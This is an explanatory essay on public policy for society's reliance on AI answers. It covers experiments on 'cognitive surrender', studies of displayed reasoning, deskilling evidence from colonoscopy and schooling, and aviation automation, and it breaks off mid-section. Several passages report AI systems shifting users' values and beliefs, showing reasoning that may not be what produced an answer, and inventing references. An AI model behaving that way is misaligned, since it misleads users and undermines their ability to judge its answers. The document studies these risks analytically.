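# Governing society's reliance on AI reasoning

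## What it means for a society to rely on AI reasoning

A society relies on AI reasoning when its people, firms and public bodies act on conclusions that AI systems have reached for them. These conclusions range from what to cook for dinner to who gets a loan or whether a sick person should see a doctor. Many come from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others come from search engines and software inside banks and government offices. Public policy has a role because nobody can check everything, and a mistake can harm people other than the person who skipped the check.

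*Reliance* means acting on or believing an AI system's output, with or without checking it. A tourist who asks a chatbot whether a museum opens on Mondays and goes because it said yes relies on it, and so does one who checks the museum's website before going. The term implies no blame, unlike *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong output that the person could have rejected. A cook who follows a chatbot's recipe and puts three tablespoons of salt into a soup for two has overrelied, because a moment's thought would have exposed the mistake. Someone who had no way to spot an error has not overrelied, however bad the result.

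*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. For example, a driver might follow satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. The driver has the same bias when the navigation is right, but it then does no harm. *Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to a tool, such as using a phone to store telephone numbers or split a restaurant bill. Most offloading is harmless, and much of it is sensible, but it can lead to deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool to do it.

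### How many people ask, and about what

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, but that may overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that an earlier study by the company counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookies, so one person with two accounts or two devices could be counted twice. The number of weekly users is probably on the order of a billion.

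The most detailed data come from the United States, where *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily, including 4% who described their use as almost constant. About four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Fewer used them for news (13%) or emotional support (one in ten). Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another one in ten did not know whether they had. So more Americans read AI summaries in search engines than use chatbots, and many of those readers never set out to consult an AI system.

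Advice makes up a large share of ChatGPT use. For 2025, the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at about 29% of use, and information-seeking and writing at about 24% each. These were still the top three uses in the summer of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). At work, people mostly use ChatGPT to produce something, such as edited text or code, while outside work they most often ask it questions.

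Health is the clearest example of advice with consequences. In a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 people, one in four US adults said they used AI for physical or mental health information (HealthDay, 2026). More than half of those users said they used it to supplement professional care, before or after seeing a doctor.

All of these figures measure use. Experiments are needed to measure how often people act on what they read and how often they check it first. In the Pew survey, three in ten adults said chatbots helped them to be productive, a similar share said chatbots kept them informed, and only 5% reported harm on either count. These are self-reports, and someone who has unknowingly accepted a false answer will still report being well informed.

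### Why dependence is not in itself a fault

The classic defence of relying on conclusions one cannot check is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). It begins with a list of things Hardwig believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

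Hardwig held that a layperson with no evidence for a claim still has good reason to believe it when an expert has evidence and the layperson has good reason to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry. This reason is unusual because it is not evidence for the claim. The case for the claim gets no stronger when one more person learns that the expert has evidence, and a chain of people trusting one another has to end with someone who has that evidence. The layperson has this reason even if they could never do the inquiry, could not judge its quality and might not understand it. Anyone who denies this must call most beliefs in a complex culture irrational and accept that individuals become less rational as their culture learns more.

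Thinking for oneself is therefore sometimes irrational, because a person who insists on working everything out alone will end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than a person who defers to experts. A patient who asks several doctors to recommend a cardiologist still depends on experts, just on more of them. Scientists also depend on one another. Hardwig's example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the teams then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article.

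Hardwig still gave laypeople some grounds for refusing to defer to experts. An expert may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, be hiding a mistake, or be covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself.

If this is right, the number of people who act on unchecked AI answers is not a measure of harm. What matters is whether they have good reason to think the source is competent and honest. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take Hardwig's point as given and ask what could supply that reason for AI. Their answer is a set of properties that others can verify: demonstrated competence, claims open to being proved wrong, and conduct that respects the norms of honest inquiry. On their view a system need not understand the truth so long as it tracks it reliably.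 (The team works at Google, which sells such systems, and Hardwig would have wanted the reader to know that.)

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, is less willing to extend the argument. The paper argues that language models reliably pass on information whose grounds people established earlier, but have no reasons of their own for it. That description is too narrow for AI in general. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, most of which nobody had established beforehand. Hila's main worry still applies, though. When correct answers are always available, people lose the incentive to understand why they are correct, and if this happens across a society, fewer people hold the evidence on which those answers ultimately rest. Hila and Marchal's team disagree more about what happens when everybody trusts a reliable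 system than about whether one user may do so.

### Where an AI system differs from a human expert

Institutions vet human experts and hold them accountable. Doctors and lawyers, and in many countries financial advisers, need a licence that a regulator can revoke. Clients harmed by negligent advice can sue. Very few patients can judge a surgeon's reasoning, but the licence and the threat of a lawsuit provide the second-hand reason that Hardwig's argument requires: someone competent has examined the surgeon, and the surgeon will face consequences for bad work.

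A general-purpose chatbot holds no licence for the advice it gives, and liability for losses caused by that advice is much less settled than it is for a doctor's. AI companies warn against relying on their tools for diagnosis, treatment or professional health advice, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. People still ask chatbots for this advice, although few would stay with a clinic that told them not to rely on its diagnoses.

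A chatbot's provider may also have a financial stake in what the user decides. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* announced that advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annualised $1 billion in revenue, and pitched the product to advertisers under the heading "Where decisions take shape". An advertisement next to an answer need not change the answer, and human advisers have long taken commissions. But in many places the law requires financial advisers to disclose their commissions, and a user applying Hardwig's test to a chatbot needs similar information.

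A family doctor may have a few thousand patients, while a leading chatbot has at least hundreds of millions of users. Testers can put one model through thousands of difficult cases before release, which no one could do with a doctor, and a single correction then reaches every user. But a single fault also reaches every user, and second opinions lose some of their value because two apps with different names may run on the same model.

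### When one user should check

Whether a check is worth the trouble depends on what it costs and what it is likely to save. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking. A user who does not check expects to lose *p × L* on average. A user who checks still suffers from the errors that slip through, which cost *p × (1 − q) × L*, and pays *c* on top. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking pays when

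*p × q × L > c*

Suppose that 2% of AI answers are wrong, and that a check catches half of the errors and takes £1 worth of the user's time. If a wrong answer wastes the whole sum at stake, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × £20, or £0.20, on a £20 purchase. That is less than it costs, so a sensible buyer skips it. The check breaks even at £100, and on a £50,000 pension transfer it is worth £500. A check that caught every error would be worth £1,000 on the same transfer, and a cautious saver would pay more.

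Over a hundred £20 purchases, a buyer who never checks loses £40 on average, while one who always checks loses £20 and spends £100 on checking. Two of the first buyer's purchases will go wrong, and in each case the buyer has overrelied, strictly speaking, if a check would have caught the error. Never checking is still the better habit here, because checking costs £100 and prevents only £20 of losses. A study that counts how often people accept wrong answers therefore does not show that they were foolish to do so, unless it also accounts for the stakes and the cost of checking.

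The rule also gives meaning to the distinction between low-stakes reliance, where an error does little harm and can be reversed, and high-stakes reliance, where an error does serious harm, is hard to reverse or affects other people. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction in law by sorting uses into tiers of risk. The same product can involve both kinds of reliance. As the United Nations panel points out, the systems that save doctors time on paperwork also answer questions from people who want a diagnosis.

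The cost of checking an AI's answer matters as much as the stakes. The obvious way to check a health answer is to visit a doctor. HealthDay reported that among Americans who had recently used AI for health information, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not afford one. Without an unchecked AI answer, that 14% may have no answer at all, so a policy that only discouraged them from asking could leave them worse off.

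### What the rule leaves out

The rule works for one well-informed person deciding about their own money. When a whole society relies on the same systems, the rule has five gaps, which are the reasons for public policy.

**Users do not know *p*.** The 2% above is an assumption. If the true error rate for that kind of question were 0.1%, the break-even point would be £2,000 instead of £100, and at 20% it would be £10. Users can tell little about the error rate from the answer itself. Language models produce fluent text more easily than factual text, and users often take confident wording as a sign of reliability, as the United Nations panel observes. A published accuracy score helps only somewhat, because it is an average over many questions and the error rate for a particular kind of question may be very different. The company that runs the system is much better placed to measure where it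 goes wrong. This is the basic argument for a transparency duty, a legal obligation to disclose that AI is used, how it behaves, how reliable it is or how it reached a result.

**People become less likely to catch errors as their skill fades**, because spotting a mistake usually takes some ability to do the task. If the chance of catching an error, *q*, drops from 50% to 5%, the check on the pension is worth £50 instead of £500, and no purchase under £1,000 is worth checking. Under the rule, people should then check less, so they get less practice and *q* falls further, even though each step is reasonable for the person who takes it. Hila derives this danger from philosophical premises and does not measure it, and how quickly real skills decay is an empirical question. If they do decay, employers have only a weak reason to pay to maintain them, because the skills earn nothing until the system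 fails, and the trained worker may have left by then.

**The loss may fall on someone else.** An official might approve or reject benefit claims on an AI system's recommendation, where a wrong rejection costs the claimant £5,000. With the same *p* and *q* as before, a £1 check is worth £50, but the claimant gains all of that and the official pays the £1. An official who applies the rule only to their own gains and losses would therefore not check. A law can shift the loss to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, by making it liable. It can also order the check directly by requiring human oversight, which means that a person can understand, question, override or stop the system.

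**Small losses add up across users.** Suppose a million people make the £20 purchase on the same system's advice. Some 20,000 of them get a wrong answer, and together they lose £400,000. If everyone checked the advice, it would cost them £1 million and save £200,000, so each buyer is right not to check. But if the provider, the organisation that develops the system and offers it under its name, could find and repair the fault for £50,000, that would be by far the cheapest check available. Buyers lose only 40 pence each on average, so they have little reason to demand the repair, and none of them can see the pattern, because that requires looking at many cases at once. This calculation also leaves out timing. Users of one model can all make the same mistake in the same week, which is known as correlated error.

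**The system may change what the user counts as a loss.** The rule takes *L* from the user's own values and assumes that those values stay the same. But a saver who wants a secure income might, over months of conversation with a chatbot, come to see caution as timidity. The saver moves the pension into a volatile investment, it falls by a third, and the saver accepts this as a normal result of being ambitious. The loss is minor by the saver's new values but disastrous by the old ones, and the formula does not specify which to use. This kind of influence, a change in a person's beliefs, values or choices caused by interacting with an AI system, is not always intended or bad, since people also change their minds for good reasons when they talk to friends and teachers. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which language models already affect political beliefs and preferences, and choice of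 words. A user cannot catch such a change by checking answers for errors, because every answer may have been accurate. Someone else would have to watch for it, and the obvious candidates, the company that built the system and the state, both have their own interests in what people come to believe.

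## Do people check AI answers? The Wharton experiments

A sensible user checks an AI's answer when the likely benefit outweighs the effort. The best-known test of whether real users do this comes from the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people solved short reasoning puzzles, most of them with access to a chatbot. The experimenters arranged for the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, without telling the participants.

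Shaw and Nave were looking for *cognitive surrender*, their term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from *cognitive offloading*, which they limit to cases where the user still directs the reasoning, such as planning a budget and using a calculator for the multiplication.

### The puzzles and the chatbot

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a standard tool in psychology. Each puzzle has an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, which add up to $1.10. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles of this type because many people have already seen the originals.

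A single addition, which requires no expert knowledge, shows that the tempting answer is wrong. Anyone who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot could therefore have caught the error, so these are cases of overreliance in the strict sense.

The experimenters built a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, into the survey page. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer to the current puzzle or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, the wrong response would have confidently explained why the answer was 10 cents.

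### What happened to accuracy and confidence

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot. Those without one solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on only a little over half the puzzles, and both averages include the puzzles on which they didn't. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

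The 79.8% figure overstates the damage, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy of about 14 percentage points is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points when it was wrong and rose by about 46 when it was right.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Some of that 12-point rise was justified, since people with the chatbot were about 5 points more accurate on average, across right and wrong advice, than people working alone. But participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not detectably less confident.

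In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, where the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. One might expect hurried people to lean on the chatbot more, but they opened it slightly less often (on 49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3%, against 74.6%). Among people in a hurry who used it at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. So a correct chatbot more than made up for the lost time, and a faulty one left its users with almost nothing. (These people had chosen to use it, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.)

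Across the experiments, participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to accept them. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) cautions employers that the staff most eager to use AI may also be the least likely to question it.

### Why some reports say 73% and others 80%

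Press reports give two figures from the paper for how often people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. Both count only puzzles where the participant opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. The higher figure, 79.8%, comes from the first experiment alone, as Shaw confirmed to Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. The lower figure, 73.2%, pools all three experiments, including a group that received payment and feedback and accepted far fewer wrong answers. In the pooled data, participants rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

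Neither figure means that three-quarters of people believe whatever an AI tells them. If we include the puzzles on which people left the chat closed, participants in the first experiment adopted the wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot would have given one. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the answer alone, so they would count someone who thought hard and made the same mistake as the chatbot as having surrendered.

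### Was it unreasonable to follow the chatbot?

The experiments measure how often people catch a chatbot's errors. In the first experiment, participants who asked the chatbot caught its errors about one time in five. The chatbot was wrong half the time, far more often than a current model would be on puzzles like these, so the experiments don't show how often AI systems err.

If the chatbot is wrong on a share *e* of puzzles, people's average accuracy is 71.0 × (1 − *e*) + 31.5 × *e*. They would do better without it if *e* were above about 0.64, the point at which this average equals the 45.8% they managed alone. With an error rate of 2%, average accuracy would be about 70%. The calculation assumes that people behave the same way at every error rate, and they may well be less watchful with a chatbot that rarely errs. But even if they got every puzzle wrong that the chatbot got wrong, the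 average at a 2% error rate would fall by less than a point.

So on this kind of task, unchecked reliance on a good chatbot easily beats unaided thought. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that deferring to a statistically superior system "may be adaptive or even optimal". In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave said that when AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Participants had good reason to expect ChatGPT to get simple arithmetic right, and Hardwig's layperson would have trusted it too. The experiments show how vulnerable such a person is when the chatbot is wrong.

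Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to avoid the objection by using advice that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. In a later experiment with no money at stake, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

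Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to such bad advice cannot be sensible delegation. That doesn't seem to follow, because the participants didn't know the advice was bad, and whether their trust was reasonable depends on what they had reason to believe. Newer models also do better on these questions. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly, though all three got the hardest one wrong.

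The drop in people's willingness to admit ignorance is harder to explain away, because it occurred even when they hadn't asked for help. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, it cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 35% to 1%. AI summaries above search results also appear automatically.

### What payment and feedback changed

Most of the Wharton participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to check them. The third experiment, with 450 people, partly addresses this objection. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group got neither bonuses nor feedback.

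Among participants who opened the chat, payment and feedback raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3% and the acceptance rate for correct answers from 87.6% to 92.2%. People had therefore become better at telling good advice from bad. The table gives the share of puzzles that each group solved.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
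| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Even the motivated group accepted most of the wrong answers it got when it consulted the chatbot. Nave's standard for a good AI system, as Wharton Executive Education reports it, is that people should gain from it when it is right and be no worse off when it is wrong. By that standard, payment and feedback did not work, because a wrong chatbot lowered the motivated group's accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, and the other group's by about 12. Payment and feedback improved people's own reasoning more than their resistance to bad advice. But the figures without a chatbot rest on one puzzle per person in this experiment, so the difference between 19 and 12 may be noise.

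The experiment combined the two remedies, so it cannot show which one worked. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payments without feedback on each item. Participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI for help slightly less often (on 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4), and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. The share of "I don't know" answers barely changed until the experimenters reminded participants of the stakes before every question, and then it rose only from 2% to 8%.

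This is only weak evidence that feedback caused most of the effect in the Wharton experiment, because people can solve a puzzle by thinking harder but cannot work out the colour of a uniform that way.

A simple calculation supports the same conclusion, however. If a chatbot is wrong half the time and a check catches half of its errors, a 20-cent reward for a correct answer makes checking worth 5 cents on average, which hardly pays for half a minute's thought. Feedback lets users learn the error rate, which a small payment cannot do. Someone who has copied three answers and seen all three marked wrong has evidence that the chatbot is unreliable, which was hard to tell from its fluent explanations.

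Participants in the Wharton experiments had a few cents at stake, so the results don't show what people do when much more depends on the answer. Scientific American describes a simulated life-and-death task in which, according to a researcher, participants "were really trying" but would still have killed many innocent people had it been real. Shaw told Dolan that the next step is field studies in medicine, law and education.

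### Where real feedback could come from

The experiment gave immediate, unambiguous feedback on every answer. Programming comes closest to this, because a failed test reveals an error at once, although a test finds only the errors it was written to catch. Legal and academic citations are nearly as good, since anyone can look up whether a case or paper exists. But somebody has to look, and Nave pointed out to The Capitol Forum that invented references have already appeared in academic papers and policy reports.

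Feedback is much worse in many of the settings where mistakes matter most. A patient with a wrong diagnosis may recover anyway or go to another doctor, and the first doctor never hears of the mistake. A saver may need decades to find out whether pension advice was sound. Lenders see which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. An official who wrongly rejects a benefit claim may learn of the mistake only if the claimant appeals.

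An employer can create feedback where none occurs naturally. Airport X-ray systems insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. A bank or benefits office could similarly plant cases with known answers among an AI system's recommendations. This would take staff time, and the office would have to remove each planted case before it affected a real person. Planted cases would also meet Nave's two conditions for good policy, that experiments support it and that it doesn't get in the way of people who already use AI well. They would do little for someone alone at home with a general-purpose chatbot, because the provider is unlikely to plant wrong answers in a product it sells.

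Laws on human oversight usually guarantee that a person can override the system. Every participant in the Wharton experiments could override the AI, but most of those who asked it for an answer and got a wrong one did not.

### Does it help to show the reasoning?

Another possible remedy is to make AI systems show how they reached an answer. Many models now write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and chatbots often show users these steps or a summary of them. A reader could in principle use them to find a mistake, but plausible reasoning might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

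In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that displayed reasoning makes a system appear to think, and so makes it seem like something people could hand a judgment to. They argue that people then defer to the system if they also believe it knows better than they do. The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no new experiment. Lack and colleagues state that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference, but they still recommend limiting its display in high-stakes settings, partly because the displayed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

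The most direct experimental test is a small study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). It showed people AI answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations.

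| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full chain of thought raised their acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Showing an argument for the answer raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Showing arguments for and against the answer did best, but the seven-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance, because each group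 judged only about 100 of them.

Other experiments show which mistakes readers miss. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues gave 800 people a chain of thought about a moral scenario and asked whether it contained an error. About two-thirds noticed a contradiction or an invented detail, but only 39% noticed that a crucial step was missing. A confident tone lowered the odds of spotting an error by almost 40%. Because every participant saw some reasoning, the experiment cannot show whether they would have deferred less without it.

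Users' opinions about what is helpful are a poor guide to design. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), a study of 50 people, found that participants preferred reasoning set out as a plan or a series of subproblems, but plain step-by-step reasoning was better for finding errors. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people rated the one-sided argument the most helpful explanation, yet they accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it.

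This evidence is too thin to justify a ban on displayed reasoning, which may help people recognise good answers. It is also a weak basis for a rule that only requires providers to display reasoning. A better rule would require providers to test whether their display helps people reject wrong answers, and to include the strongest argument against an answer if further trials confirm that this works. For high-stakes uses, Lack and colleagues compare AI to medicines, which doctors prescribe because trials show that they work, often without knowing exactly how. On that view, a transparency duty should put measured reliability ahead of explanations. A loan applicant whom a bank rejects still needs to know the bank's actual reasons to contest the decision, but a displayed chain of thought may not contain them.

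## Colonoscopy and flying: keeping skills that automation replaces

Deskilling makes an AI system's mistakes harder to catch. The best-known evidence that experts can lose skills quickly comes from a study of colonoscopy in Poland.

### Four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark possible adenomas. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

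Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of examinations that found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative fall of about 21%. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

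The study cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who went without the software over the same months. Other changes that winter could be responsible. On 1 January 2022, for example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those clinics' autumn rates had been unusually high by chance.

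The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have meant a rate of about 34% here. So detection was lower than expected both with and without AI. A loss of skill that the software only partly made up for would explain this, but so would busier clinics or different patients.

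Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change in attention, which might reverse much faster than a loss of ability. The team said, in reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

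### Two studies that found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. For the seven less experienced doctors, they were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

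This offers only limited reassurance. There were so few experienced doctors that the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. AI also didn't improve the experienced doctors' performance while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the study tested them without it, while the Norwegians had given it up. (Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies.) But a Japanese study does not fit this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Unaided detection did not decline, even though AI was in use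 in the other rooms throughout. Doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also warned of possible bias because the team included developers of the software.

The two other studies did not reproduce the Polish result, but neither is strong enough to refute it. The result justifies a randomised trial, but not keeping AI out of colonoscopy. The AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at veterans' facilities that adopted the software and fell slightly at those that did not.

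### What fifteen minutes with a chatbot does

Experiments that assign people to AI at random can establish cause, but most of them are very short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some participants could get the answers from GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

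That experiment was flawed because it excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants could easily pass that bar with a chatbot. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the chatbot. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. People had also used the chatbot in very different ways, which the average doesn't show.

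| Second experiment | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Had no chatbot | 77% | 7% |
| Mostly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Mostly asked for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had the chatbot but did not use it | 89% | 7% |

These groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

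The experiments show that taking answers from a chatbot can make people do worse a few minutes later. They did not measure effects the next day, let alone after years of use. They also measure missed practice more than lost skill, since the comparison group had just worked through the same problems unaided. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), another randomised experiment, found the opposite. Undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and the advantage remained a week later. The results may differ because a chatbot can explain a new topic well, while most people need practice to get better at fractions.

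### Two years of homework

The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), covers 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county. It combines 30 months of school records with a survey that asked students when they had started using AI. Because students started at different times, the researchers could compare how a student's scores changed after starting with how scores changed over the same months among students who never did.

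Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. These are percentages of the average score, so if the average was 70 marks, a 20% drop would be 14 marks. Entrance exam scores fell more slowly, but among students who had used AI for at least two years, they were down by 24% for high school and 18% for college.

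The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of established users who finished their homework faster than almost anyone without AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results. This is consistent with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people who asked for hints scored better.

However, students were not assigned to AI at random, and a teenager might start using a chatbot because they have lost interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students without AI had a drop as large as the average AI user's. This rules out ordinary slumps, but the size of the effect is hard to explain. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls the fall of 1.4 standard deviations in monthly exam scores "extraordinarily large", yet Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI saved students only 5–6% of their weekly study time. They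 suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study, and that the same students probably also used AI to avoid other schoolwork. The two-year figures also depend on self-reported start dates and on the few students who had started using AI by mid-2023.

If the results are even partly right, they matter more for policy than the colonoscopy studies do. But they concern a different problem, because a 14-year-old who hands homework to AI never acquires the kind of skill that a doctor with decades of experience could lose. None of these studies follows working adults through years of chatbot use, so nobody knows whether an accountant or a lawyer who uses one every day will be worse at the job without it in 2030.

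### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airlines have faced this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying on a modern airliner. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that machines take over the routine work and leave people with the hardest cases, for which they now get the least practice. She called this an irony of automation.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators called for more training in flying by hand at high altitude. Four years later, the crew of Asiana Flight 214 came in to land at San Francisco in clear weather, wrongly believing that the automatic throttle was maintaining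 their speed. The plane hit a sea wall, and three passengers died. US investigators recommended that the airline let its pilots fly by hand more often.

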